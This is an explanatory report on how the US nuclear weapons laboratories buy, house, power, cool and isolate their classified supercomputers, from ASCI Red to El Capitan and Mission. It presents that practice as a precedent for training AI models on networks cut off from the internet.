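# Classified supercomputing at the US nuclear weapons laboratories as a precedent for isolated AI training

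## The weapons laboratories and why their computers are classified

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy (DOE), maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It oversees three weapons laboratories, often called the tri-labs: Lawrence Livermore in California, and Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico. Livermore and Los Alamos design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon. All three run large supercomputers, several of them the fastest in the world in their day, to simulate how a weapon ages, survives a crash or explodes. The leading machines do this work on networks with no connection to the internet, because the calculations contain weapon design secrets.

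That practice interests people who want to protect AI models from theft. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both take very large computers, and AI companies normally do both on networks that staff or customers reach over the internet, which gives a thief a possible way in. The weapons laboratories have run some of the world's largest computers in isolation for decades, using hardware from commercial vendors, so they are the obvious place to look for a working example.

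### From test explosions to simulation

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests from 1945 onwards, most of them underground. The last was a Los Alamos test, Divider, on September 23, 1992, according to *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), an official history from the Advanced Simulation & Computing Program, which pays for the weapons computers. A moratorium followed. In 1995 President Clinton announced that the country would keep its arsenal without explosive testing (Russell, 2015, *‘ASCI’ Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*). The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it.

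Weapons designers had used computers since the 1950s, but they treated test results as the final authority. *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who all ran weapons computing at Livermore, describes the old method. A designer simulated a device and compared the result with a test. If the two disagreed, the designer adjusted parameters in the code until they matched. The calibrated code was then good enough for other devices, provided they resembled the tested one in both design and test conditions.

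Without new tests, that proviso began to fail. The designers had expected to replace each weapon about every 25 years, but now had to keep the old ones. As plutonium decays, it leaves small amounts of helium inside the metal. Factories can no longer reproduce some of the original materials and processes, so replacement parts differ from the ones that were tested. Each change makes the weapon less like the device used to calibrate the code.

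The laboratories set out to replace the adjustable parameters with better models of the underlying physics, which created the demand for computing. A simulation code divides the weapon into cells and advances them through small steps of time. Better physics models need smaller cells. They also need three dimensions. The typical code of the 1980s worked in two and assumed that the object was symmetrical around an axis, so it had to represent a flaw on one side as a ring running all the way around. In three dimensions, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight. In the simpler numerical methods, the time step has to shrink in proportion, which doubles the number of steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. Cells a tenth as wide require 10,000 times the work. McCoy and colleagues estimated that the problems the laboratories needed to solve were thousands to millions of times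 the size of the largest ones of the early 1990s.

Experiments still supply part of the evidence. Scientists fire lasers at small targets at Livermore's National Ignition Facility and X-ray mock weapons as they implode. They also conduct subcritical tests, which Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes as using explosives to compress plutonium without starting a nuclear explosion. Scientists check new codes against the old test records, and the codes have exposed misreadings in the records. DOE named the whole effort stockpile stewardship. Its chief architect was Victor Reis, who headed DOE's defence programmes from 1993 to 1999. According to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever*, Reis kept funding at its level from the testing years, roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a year, and had the laboratories take turns building the world's largest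 computers.

Many people at first doubted that simulation could replace nuclear testing. The Advanced Simulation & Computing Program now calls the result an amazing accomplishment, and simulation is central to the annual reports on the state of each weapon. But the programme is judging its own work, and the US has not detonated a nuclear weapon since to check that judgement.

President Trump put the policy in some doubt in autumn 2025, when he directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons tests, and that later statements from the administration left it unclear whether the president meant explosions or missile flights. In September 2026, NNSA conducted an underground experiment in Nevada with chemical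 explosives to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

### The ASC programme and its machines

In the early 1990s the laboratories were poorly prepared for a computing race. Livermore's computing centre shrank from 225 staff in 1989 to 132 in 1992, and money for new machines ran out. David Nowak, who became the laboratory's first executive for the new computing programme, once showed its senior managers a slide that ranked Livermore's computing capability slightly below Finland's.

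The supercomputer industry was also struggling. Government orders had fallen with the end of the Cold War, personal computers had taken over the market, and several makers of parallel machines had gone bankrupt. The weapons programme could not wait for industry to build what it needed, so DOE launched the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in 1995, under Reis and Gil Weigand of Sandia. *High-Performance Computing for National Security*, a Los Alamos brochure, describes its purpose as developing codes and hardware "far more rapidly than the commercial market would achieve". In 2005 ASCI became the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme (ASC), which still pays for the weapons codes and the machines.

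ASCI began with the laboratories' calculation that they needed about 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, to start moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional simulations. That meant a roughly 10,000-fold increase in computing power in about ten years. The programme relied on machines made of thousands of commercial processors working in parallel, which nobody had yet assembled reliably at that scale. To spread the risk, it paid for three designs at once: ASCI Red at Sandia with Intel, Blue Pacific at Livermore with IBM, and Blue Mountain at Los Alamos with SGI.

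ASCI Red, with more than 9,000 off-the-shelf Pentium Pro chips, passed one teraflop in December 1996. Its designers had predicted a hardware interruption every 27 hours on average, but the machine averaged several hundred hours between interruptions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. Livermore's Purple reached the 100-teraflop goal on schedule in 2005 and gave the laboratories an entry-level 3D simulation of a complete weapon. It took about 15 more years before 3D codes could be used routinely at a resolution fine enough for design work. Livermore first demonstrated such use on Sierra around 2019, and McCoy and colleagues expected it to become standard practice on El Capitan in 2025.

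A leading machine lasts about five years. ASCI Red ran for almost ten, and it was still reliable when Sandia shut it down in 2006. By then it shared a crowded building with a newer machine of about 60 teraflops, and its own 3 teraflops no longer justified the floor space, electricity and cooling it used. ASC keeps buying new machines because old ones become uneconomic to run and because its codes need finer resolution.

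In the early 2010s the programme adopted a regular system for buying computers. Its advanced technology systems are leading machines, bought partly to improve computer design. Since Trinity in 2015, they have gone alternately to Los Alamos and Livermore. Its commodity technology systems are smaller clusters of standard parts for everyday work at all three laboratories. The next large machines, Mission and Vision, will go to Los Alamos, and NNSA (2026) expects them to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

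| Machine | Laboratory | Deployed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1996 | Stockpile simulation; first machine to reach one teraflop; retired 2006 |
| ASCI White | Livermore | 2000 | Stockpile simulation, in the second wave of parallel machines |
| Purple | Livermore | 2005 | First entry-level 3D simulation of a complete weapon |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | Finely resolved 3D weapons calculations; first machine to reach one petaflop |
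| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | Weapons simulation on about 1.5 million processor cores; retired 2020 |
| Trinity | Los Alamos, shared with Sandia | 2015 | Existing weapons codes, and their conversion to newer kinds of processor |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | High-resolution 3D simulation for weapon assessments and for refurbishing the W80 warhead |
| Crossroads | Los Alamos, shared with Sandia | 2023 | Weapons simulation on conventional processors |
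| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | Routine 3D weapons simulation; NNSA's first exascale machine |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2024 | AI research |

### Secret Restricted Data and the Q clearance

US law puts nuclear weapons information in a separate category of secrets called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, which follows the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, defines the category as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government formally declassifies or removes it. According to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Act also gives the department authority over Restricted Data throughout the government.

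Weapons simulation clearly falls within the definition. The input describes a weapon's shape and materials, the code contains what the laboratories know about how such weapons work, and the output predicts how the weapon will perform.

Restricted Data is a category, and each piece of it also has a level of Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on the harm a leak could do. The federal regulation (as hosted by CustomsMobile) reserves Secret for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Most of the work on the weapons computers is Secret Restricted Data.

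The Department of Energy (DOE) grants two main kinds of clearance, L and Q, which correspond roughly to Secret and Top Secret clearances elsewhere in the government. At other agencies, someone with a Secret clearance can read ordinary Secret documents, but DOE requires a Q clearance for Secret Restricted Data because it considers that data more sensitive, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on clearances. Investigators look into an applicant's past homes, jobs, finances, foreign travel, drug use and police record. The government traditionally reinvestigated clearance holders every five years, but it has been replacing this with continuous checks, including automatic notices from the FBI about a holder's criminal record.

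A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but doesn't entitle them to any particular piece of it. Under the need-to-know principle, which the Department of Energy's *What to Expect When Being Processed* (2022) explains to applicants, access also depends on what information the job requires. Two physicists at the same laboratory, both with Q clearances, may have no right to read each other's files.

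### Classified networks and air gaps

The weapons programme at Livermore has kept its computers on their own protected network since the laboratory's early days, and for a long time this left other scientists there with little computing. Computational biologists could use the big machines only by collaborating with someone who had time on them, and many bought desktop workstations instead. Livermore did pass on some old weapons computers for unclassified work, and in 1974 a national computing centre for fusion research opened there with a machine the weapons programme had retired. Security rules now largely prohibit such transfers, so the laboratory buys separate machines for open research. Some are smaller versions of classified machines: Lassen of Sierra, and Tuolumne of El Capitan.

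Isolation also made repairs harder. In 1994 Livermore installed a parallel computer from Meiko, a British-owned company, and moved it to the classified side before anyone had found its worst performance problems, because the weapons designers were anxious to start. Most of Meiko's engineers were British citizens, so laboratory staff had to escort them on the computer floor, which McCoy and colleagues remember as difficult for everyone.

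A classified network has government approval for secret data and no connection to the internet. It can still span a continent, because encrypted lines can link secure sites. In June 2026, NNSA opened a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, that connects its laboratories, factories and other sites (NNSA 2026). It was the first cloud with NNSA-wide authorization to process Secret Restricted Data.

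Air gap is a stricter term, meaning that two networks have no electronic connection, by cable or by radio. According to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, transferring a file requires copying it to a USB drive or similar device and carrying it across. A one-way link, whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, falls between an air gap and an ordinary connection. At the laboratories, it carries files from the unclassified side to the classified side, so new software can come in but nothing can go out by the same route. A network with a one-way link or an encrypted line to another site is cut off from the internet but not fully air-gapped, although people often describe any classified computer that way.

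### Flops and numerical precision

Engineers measure the speed of both weapons computers and AI clusters in flops, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. A one-teraflop machine performs a trillion (10¹²) operations each second, a petaflop machine a thousand trillion (10¹⁵), and an exaflop machine a million trillion (10¹⁸).

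Speed figures for these computers mean little unless the precision of the numbers is also given. Weapons codes mostly use 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over very many time steps. AI training can use much less precise numbers, of 16 bits or even 8. Chips process these shorter numbers faster, so the same machine may do several times more operations per second for AI than for weapons physics. A fair comparison between a weapons computer and an AI cluster has to use the same precision.

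Hardware for the two kinds of work has nonetheless converged. For Roadrunner, IBM modified a chip similar to the one in the PlayStation 3 to offer double-precision arithmetic. Ten years later, Sierra got more than 90% of its computing power from NVIDIA graphics processors, the same family of chips that AI companies were buying to train their models. According to the programme's history, these processors are very well suited to machine learning because they provide so much low-precision arithmetic.

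## How the machines are bought

The ASC programme buys computers in two ways. For an advanced technology system such as El Capitan, it pays a vendor to finish designing the machine and then build it, and the main chips may not exist when the vendor bids. For commodity technology systems, it chooses parts that are on the market or soon will be, and buys many similar clusters under one contract.

The programme needs both leading machines and commodity clusters because the leading machines do not speed up all of its work equally. On Sierra, the large weapons codes ran at least ten times as fast as on the same number of commodity nodes (the linked computers that make up a cluster). That gain came mostly with 3D problems. 2D problems, which still made up much of the weapons work, typically ran only two to three times as fast, according to McCoy and colleagues, so Livermore could leave them on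 the commodity clusters.

### Commodity clusters

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one competition for all three laboratories to buy CTS-2, the second generation of commodity systems. In its *Proposal Evaluation and Proposal Preparation Instructions* (2020), Livermore asked each bidder to design a "scalable unit", a block of nodes that the laboratories could combine in groups of two, four, eight or twelve to make clusters of different sizes. A single contract was to cover deliveries from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, and the units would include newer parts as those parts reached the market.

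This saves the laboratories from holding a new competition for every cluster, but it exposes them to four years of changing prices. Livermore therefore preferred bidders who would limit price adjustments to memory and perhaps solid-state drives, and hold all prices for at least the first two years. It also wanted at least three years of maintenance, a stock of spare parts on site, and a statement of how long replacement parts would stay identical to the originals. The contract was to go to the bid with the best overall value, not necessarily the cheapest.

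Lynx, a 952-node cluster that went into production at Livermore in June 2026, is built from standard parts. It uses Dell servers and Intel processors and will run some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*. Its network came from Cornelis, whose development work the ASC programme had helped to fund. Livermore sometimes buys such research separately from any machine. Its *Draft Statement of Work* (2021), for example, invited companies to propose paid research on the next generation of supercomputer networks.

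### Stating the need and finding the money

The purchase of a leading machine starts with a requirements document for headquarters. For El Capitan, Livermore gave each requirement a minimum and a goal. The machine had to run full-system science problems at least six times as fast as Sierra, with a goal of twelve times. It had to average at least four days between failures that needed a person to step in, with a goal of six days. A machine that falls short of a minimum is not worth buying, but when bids arrive, the laboratory can accept less than the goal on one requirement in exchange for more on another.

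The president's budget for fiscal year 2018 included a planning figure of $250 million for an NNSA machine, too little for an exascale computer. Energy Secretary Rick Perry had heard that Livermore would not get one, and when he visited on March 26, 2018, he asked whether that was true. He then asked the laboratory for a budget that would make one possible. Livermore requested about $500 million more over five years and received part of it. McCoy and colleagues think Livermore's machine, El Capitan, would very likely have fallen short of exascale if Perry had not asked.

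### One request for three laboratories

Livermore bought Sierra and El Capitan jointly with Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, two laboratories that do open research under the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The partnership is called CORAL, for Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore. In the first round, Livermore issued one request for proposals on behalf of all three. *Acquisition of the next generation Leadership Systems* (Coghlan and Bland, 2014) describes a plan for two jointly managed development contracts and three contracts to build machines, with each laboratory negotiating its own build contract.

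A joint order attracts more attention from vendors, whose designs mostly follow commercial markets far larger than the department's own demand. It also pools the laboratories' experts and research money. There was also a political reason to buy jointly, since the Office of Science had strong support for buying computers and NNSA could add a national security argument that worked well in Congress.

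In a request for proposals, the buyer sorts its requirements by importance. The CORAL laboratories set few mandatory requirements and worded them to allow different designs, because a bid that misses one is rejected. Most of the rest were targets, meaning levels that buyer and vendor both reasonably expected to reach if the development work succeeded. The laboratories also asked for speed on particular applications instead of prescribing the speed of each component, because a machine with a very high theoretical peak speed can still run weapons codes badly.

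The Office of Science required Oak Ridge and Argonne to choose different vendors. Having two designs maintained price competition and protected the department if one technology failed or one company ran into trouble. Livermore and Oak Ridge chose IBM machines with NVIDIA graphics processors, which became Sierra and Summit. Argonne chose Aurora, an Intel machine built around a planned processor called Knights Hill. The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals* reported that the parties changed Argonne's contract in 2017 to replace that design with a later one from Intel and Cray. Summit and Sierra still went ahead, and in 2018 they ranked first and second among the world's fastest computers.

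Oak Ridge issued the request for the second round, CORAL-2, in March 2018. The request was for at least two exascale machines, costing up to $1.8 billion, according to Feldman's *DOE Shifts Exascale Plans into High Gear* (2018).

### Choosing the vendor

In the first CORAL round, eight technical teams evaluated the bids, covering subjects such as hardware, system software, file systems and facilities. Each team had three people from each CORAL laboratory and one from Los Alamos or Sandia, whose scientists would also use the Livermore machine. The teams studied the proposals for three weeks and then met for two days to assess them. The laboratories rely mainly on this review to guard against promises that a vendor can't keep.

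A buying team of managers, technical leaders and procurement staff then chose the pair of proposals that offered the government the best value. Projected performance on the laboratories' applications counted more than any other criterion. The team also weighed price, schedule, risk, the supplier's qualities and how much the two designs differed.

CORAL-2 drew four credible bids, and both Livermore and Oak Ridge chose Cray. This was the first time since ASCI began that Livermore had turned down IBM for a major system. IBM then backed away from the supercomputer business, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray. McCoy and colleagues count only HPE and Intel as remaining bidders, which they think is a bad sign for future purchases. Livermore has responded by maintaining its own operating system, TOSS, so that a company with good hardware but no proven supercomputer software can still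 bid.

### Paid development, then construction

The winning vendor signs two linked contracts, one for nonrecurring engineering (the one-time design work for a new product) and one for building the machine. The build contract includes a "go/no-go" decision informed by the results of the engineering work. Most of the performance figures are targets until a "go" decision makes them firm requirements.

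This arrangement helps because nobody knows at signing exactly how fast an unfinished chip will be. A vendor that had to guarantee a speed would promise too little or charge for the risk, while a laboratory that accepted a vague promise might have to pay for a disappointing machine. The checkpoint lets the laboratory see the results of the development work before it commits to construction.

El Capitan's dates illustrate the process. Most of them come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024). The original price and delivery date come from the laboratory's *DOE/NNSA, Lab Announce Partnership with Cray to Develop NNSA's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019).

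| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Oak Ridge issues the joint request for proposals |
| Mid-2018 | Four credible bids arrive; Livermore and Oak Ridge choose Cray |
| August 2019 | Livermore announces signed contracts worth $600 million for more than 1.5 exaflops, with delivery expected in late 2022 |
| October–December 2019 | Livermore and Cray settle on AMD processors |
| July–September 2020 | They amend the contract to match |
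| April–June 2021 | A further amendment improves the design of the nodes |
| Fiscal year 2023 (from October 2022) | Delivery begins |
| Fiscal year 2024 | Livermore has all the hardware in place |

Livermore signed the main contract for El Capitan with Cray before choosing the processors. Cray's bid had offered several kinds of node from different suppliers, so Livermore could make those suppliers compete again. Livermore also argued that it should get newer technology because its machine was due a year after Oak Ridge's. AMD brought forward its next chip, the MI300A, in which ordinary and graphics processors share the same fast memory. Oak Ridge took an earlier AMD chip. El Capitan's expected speed rose from 1.5 exaflops to well over 2.

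The newer chip, the MI300A, ran late, and waiting for it used up much of the slack in the schedule. Cray's new system software had proved slow to stabilise at other sites. Livermore had already decided to run TOSS instead, and it wrote that change into the contract before the final "go".

Livermore buys such machines through lease-to-own agreements, which spread the cost over several years. It had done this for two decades, but El Capitan's size drew attention, and the Department of Energy had added a new approval process. The resulting delays threatened the schedule and seriously worried HPE. McCoy and colleagues describe the financing as a crisis worse than any of the purchase's technical problems.

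The last step is acceptance testing, in which the laboratories check the finished machine with benchmark programs they also use to compare bids. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *ATS-5 Benchmarks* explains this process for its next system. The vendor therefore has to demonstrate the performance it projected in its bid on the actual machine. At Livermore, the financing plan for El Capitan tied portions of the cost to acceptance milestones.

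### Prices and the next machines

El Capitan cost $600 million, much more per machine than Sierra and Summit, which together cost at least $325 million. Sierra was delivered faster than El Capitan. Livermore signed the contract with IBM in November 2014, deliveries began in 2017, and the lab accepted the machine in 2018.

Los Alamos is now buying Mission, the fifth advanced technology system, and Vision, a companion for unclassified work. The laboratory circulated draft specifications and benchmarks among vendors in fiscal year 2024, before issuing a formal request. The programme planned a review by a federally funded research centre to meet a reporting requirement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. On October 28, 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that Los Alamos had selected HPE and NVIDIA. HPE, the prime contractor, described the two machines as part of a $370 million Department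 of Energy investment. The project still depended on future appropriations, according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025).

Mission will have three sections. Ranger, which uses only conventional processors, will run the most complex 3D weapons simulations. Sandstone will have graphics processors for smaller simulations and for training AI models, including some with more than 500 billion parameters. Starlight will closely link 72 graphics processors to run large AI models. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) gives planned delivery dates of November 2026 for Starlight and September 2027 for the other two sections. Classified production is to start in March 2028.

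### Designing for secret work from open codes

A vendor has to know how the weapons codes use a computer, but most of its engineers are not allowed to see those codes. The laboratories therefore use proxy applications, which are short unclassified programs that imitate how a larger code calculates and moves data. UMT stands in for Teton, a code for radiation transport, and Quicksilver for Mercury, which follows large numbers of simulated particles. The CORAL benchmarks combined such programs with some larger scientific applications and with small code fragments for testing a single node. Anyone can read these benchmarks, and Livermore has released the ones for its next leading machine, ATS-6, under an open licence.

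For Sierra, the work then moved in stages from open code towards the classified applications. *LLNL Center of Excellence Work Items for Q9-Q10 period* (Neely, 2016) describes how engineers from IBM and NVIDIA worked alongside Livermore's programmers under the development contract. They began with the open proxies, and some moved on to production codes that were unclassified but subject to export controls. Ardra and Teton were restricted to "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents, and most of the others, including Mercury, were restricted to US citizens. Livermore's own staff passed on what they learned to the teams preparing the classified applications. When an off-site engineer needed to see a bug, the laboratory could reproduce it in a proxy.

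Proxies, however, omit some features of the production codes. Livermore's trial programs for fluid motion had mostly used simple formulas for how a material responds to pressure and heat. The production codes look up that behaviour in tables that can take several hundred megabytes for each process, and it was unclear whether those tables should be kept in the graphics processors' memory. Teton's methods had also changed since programmers derived UMT from it. A year before Sierra's delivery, Neely wanted to shift as much effort as possible from the proxies to the production codes.

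Livermore carried the remaining risk. When it chose Sierra's design, it had not successfully run a large weapons-style application on graphics processors, and even the demanding benchmarks did not reproduce the difficulties of the full codes. Its programmers spent about a quarter of their effort over four years preparing for the machine. So open benchmarks were enough for IBM to design a good computer, but the laboratory had to adapt its secret software largely by itself.

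Los Alamos has tried to influence the chips earlier in their development. In 2014 it began working with vendors including NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cray on co-design, in which the buyer's programmers and the vendor's engineers adjust software and hardware to suit each other. Many weapons codes read from scattered places in memory, which leaves ordinary processors waiting for data. The laboratory studied these patterns and asked for modest changes to products that the companies would sell widely anyway. It expects each Ranger node to run the three laboratories' codes more than three times as fast as a Crossroads node, with little work beyond recompiling them.

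### Checks on parts

Little is public about how the laboratories check parts for tampering. The CTS-2 instructions come closest to describing what a buyer learns about its supply. They required bidders to price every component in each configuration, down to the processor and motherboard, and to supply price information from their subcontractors. Livermore also assessed bidders' finances, past performance, and manufacturing and testing facilities. Its published evaluation factors cover value and reliability, but not hidden changes to hardware or the country where a part was made.

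Livermore's $18 million order from British-owned Meiko set off a political dispute over security and national competitiveness. The laboratory kept the order, and McCoy and colleagues write that nearly every later system met similar difficulties, sometimes over approvals. They don't describe any inspection of the hardware. Inspection matters more now that the laboratories deliberately buy chips similar to those sold commercially, because a flaw or a planted change in a widely sold processor could also reach a classified machine.

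## Power, cooling and floor space

Livermore signed the contract for El Capitan in August 2019, but its facility staff had been planning the machine's power and cooling since 2014. New substations and cooling towers take years to approve, design and build. If a laboratory started only after ordering the computer, the racks could arrive before there was electricity to run them. A year of waiting would waste about a fifth of a leading machine's useful life. Auten and Epperly, in *The Road to El Capitan*, call the building work a prerequisite for installing the machine.

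### What a site has to supply

Electricity reaches the laboratory over high-voltage lines. Substations and transformers lower the voltage in stages to a level usable by the racks, the cabinets that hold the nodes. Almost all of that energy turns into heat inside the racks, and water carries most of the heat outside to cooling towers.

El Capitan's 87 compute racks, file system and supporting equipment weigh 1.3 million pounds (about 590 tonnes), according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan Fun Facts*. The computer room's floor is raised 48 inches above the concrete to leave space for pipes and cables. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that this floor could hold 250 pounds per square foot, or up to 500 with extra bracing, but that the exascale machines would need 315. ServeTheHome, a technology site, learned on a visit that Livermore had reinforced the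 floor for racks of roughly 9,000 pounds each. Because the area has earthquakes, the racks also stand on seismic bases that hold them in place.

A classified machine needs a guarded perimeter around all of this, and Livermore already had one. When the laboratory let a journalist into the El Capitan machine room in January 2025, shortly before the classified work began, it checked the journalist's details in advance and issued a badge. Phones are normally banned there, according to ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025).

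Building a new site includes building its security perimeter. The contractor Kiewit describes a government computing centre with its own 160-megavolt-ampere substation (enough for roughly 160 megawatts) and a full perimeter security system. The building stands 300 feet back from a fence designed to stop vehicles. Design and construction took two and a half years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is planning a classified computing building of about 329,000 square feet, designed from the start to meet the intelligence agencies' rules for secure facilities.

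### Building 453

Livermore's leading machines stand in Building 453, which opened in 2004. Mark Seager and Michel McCoy of the computing centre worked out its basic requirements one afternoon in 1997. They wanted enough room and power for two 100-teraflop machines at once, which came to about 15 megawatts and 50,000 square feet of floor without pillars.

They also wanted a building that could grow, but left this out of the formal requirements to avoid extra government scrutiny. NNSA first made them survey the laboratory for an existing building that would be cheaper to convert. They then chose a site with few buried pipes and cables, beside a car park where a substation could go later. The building cost about $91 million. Headquarters cut the floor to 48,000 square feet, but McCoy and colleagues write that power and cooling proved to be the critical needs.

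### The modernization project

By 2014 the facility team, led by Anna Maria Bailey, could see that Building 453 would not support two exascale machines at once. The team asked several manufacturers how much the next two machines, El Capitan and a successor planned for 2028, would weigh and how much power and cooling they would need. It used the answers to plan the Exascale Computing Facility Modernization project.

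| | At opening in 2004 | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical capacity | 12 megawatts | 45 megawatts | 85 megawatts |
| Cooling capacity | 6,800 tons | 10,000 tons | 28,000 tons |
| Computer floor | 48,000 square feet | 48,000 square feet | 48,000 square feet |

A ton of cooling removes heat at the rate that would melt one ton of ice in a day, or about 3.5 kilowatts. The 28,000 tons can therefore remove about 98 megawatts of heat, somewhat more than the electrical system can deliver.

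The upgrade had a budget of just under $100 million. A new building would have cost about $350 million, and McCoy and colleagues think that price would have ended the plan. Even so, NNSA's construction officials doubted that the laboratory could manage the upgrade and put it through their full approval process. Congress approved $23 million for fiscal year 2019, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Kansas City Company Gets Livermore Design Contract to Support Future Exascale Computers* (2018). The engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, which won the design contract, split the job into two phases. Crews removed buildings and light poles and rerouted utilities in the first phase, and built the new power and cooling systems in the second.

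Construction began in 2020, AFCEA reported. Crews put up new transmission lines, switches and substations, with the electrical yard and cooling towers a few hundred feet west of the building. McCoy and colleagues say the crews finished in late 2021, ahead of schedule and under budget. NNSA formally approved completion on May 5, 2022 (NNSA, 2022). It took about eight years to get from recognising the shortage to an approved solution, and only about two of those years were spent on construction.

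### How much power the machines use

El Capitan can draw about 36 megawatts, compared with 11 for Sierra. Livermore had set a limit of 40 megawatts and a goal of 20, and expected from the beginning to end up near the limit.

| Machine | Deployed | Peak speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 2005 | 93 teraflops | 7.5 megawatts, including cooling |
| Sequoia | 2012 | 20 petaflops | 9.6 megawatts at peak |
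| Sierra | 2018 | 125 petaflops | 11 megawatts supplied |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 2.79 exaflops | About 36 megawatts at most |

El Capitan is about 30,000 times as fast as Purple and draws about five times the power. Most of the speedup came from more efficient chips, which is why a building from 2004 can still house the newest machine. Even 36 megawatts is far less than the gigawatts that companies now plan for AI sites.

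These figures are mostly maximums, and everyday use can be far lower. *A Global Perspective on Supercomputer Power Provisioning* (Patki, Rountree and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly five years of power readings from Sierra. The median was 2.9 megawatts and the highest was 4.3, although Livermore had provided capacity for 11. The readings were three hours apart, so they could have missed short peaks.

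Livermore arrived at 11 megawatts the traditional way, by adding up the maximum draw of every component. This precaution cost little when a whole machine used less than a megawatt, but with the largest machines it can leave many megawatts of expensive equipment idle. Some programs, however, come close to the maximum. Summit, Sierra's sister machine at Oak Ridge, averaged 6.5 megawatts over five years, but one highly tuned application reached 13.0 of the 14.4 megawatts supplied during acceptance testing. Memory tests on Trinity at Los Alamos exceeded the supplier's stated maximum by more than 20%.

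A site can also install more hardware than it can run at full power and cap the hardware's power draw. Engineers tested a cap 21% below the normal limit for each node on part of Hawk, a supercomputer in Stuttgart. A benchmark that spends most of its time on arithmetic lost 38% of its speed, while one that mostly waits for data from memory lost only 4.5%. Many weapons codes are closer to the memory-bound benchmark. AI training relies heavily on dense matrix arithmetic, so a site built for it would probably benefit less from a cap.

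### Direct liquid cooling

Building 453 began with 30 air handlers, each able to move 88,000 cubic feet of air a minute. Air carries heat poorly, and by the time of Sierra the laboratory was already removing some of these units to make room for power and water equipment. El Capitan has no fans at all, according to HPE's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. It uses direct liquid cooling, in which liquid flows through the racks and right up to the chips:

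1. A metal cold plate sits on top of each processor. Liquid flows through the plate and absorbs the heat.
2. The warm liquid goes to a cooling distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat passes through metal walls into a separate loop of building water, and the cooled liquid returns to the processors.
3. Pumps send the warmed building water through large pipes to the outdoor cooling plant.
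4. In the cooling towers, some water evaporates, which cools the rest. Further heat exchangers can keep the tower water apart from the cleaner water inside.
5. The cooled building water flows back to the distribution units.

The two separate indoor loops let the vendor control the liquid that touches its hardware. Dirt or corrosion could block the narrow channels in a cold plate. Some older Livermore machines took building water directly, but a laboratory engineer told Data Center Dynamics that vendors increasingly wanted their own loop.

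Livermore planned for building water supplied at between 2 and 32°C. At the upper end of that range, cooling towers can remove much of the heat without refrigeration. El Capitan circulates 5 million to 9 million gallons a day. At the higher flow and full power, the water would warm by about 22°C on each pass. Most of the water is recirculated, so the machine consumes far less than the daily flow.

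Engineers measure a computing centre's energy overhead by its power usage effectiveness, which is the total energy the centre uses divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Building 453 had a ratio of 1.1 to 1.2 before the upgrade. The project's minimum standard was 1.08, meaning an overhead of 8% of the computers' own use, and the engineers hoped for 1.02. They still expected to need air for 10% to 20% of the building's cooling.

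### Warning the utility

A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously, which is hard when one customer can switch megawatts on or off almost instantly. The processors in a supercomputer often work through the same job in step, so their demand rises and falls together. This demand can change within a single cycle of alternating current, a sixtieth of a second, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2013).

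Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory show that power demand from its Sequoia supercomputer had swings of 3 to 6 megawatts during four days of measurements in April 2013. Shutting the machine down for maintenance could quickly cut demand by 5 megawatts. The laboratory can warn its electricity providers of planned maintenance, but not of a crash or a large job ending early. OSIsoft, a maker of monitoring software, says the swings led Livermore and its providers to work together more closely on measuring and managing demand.

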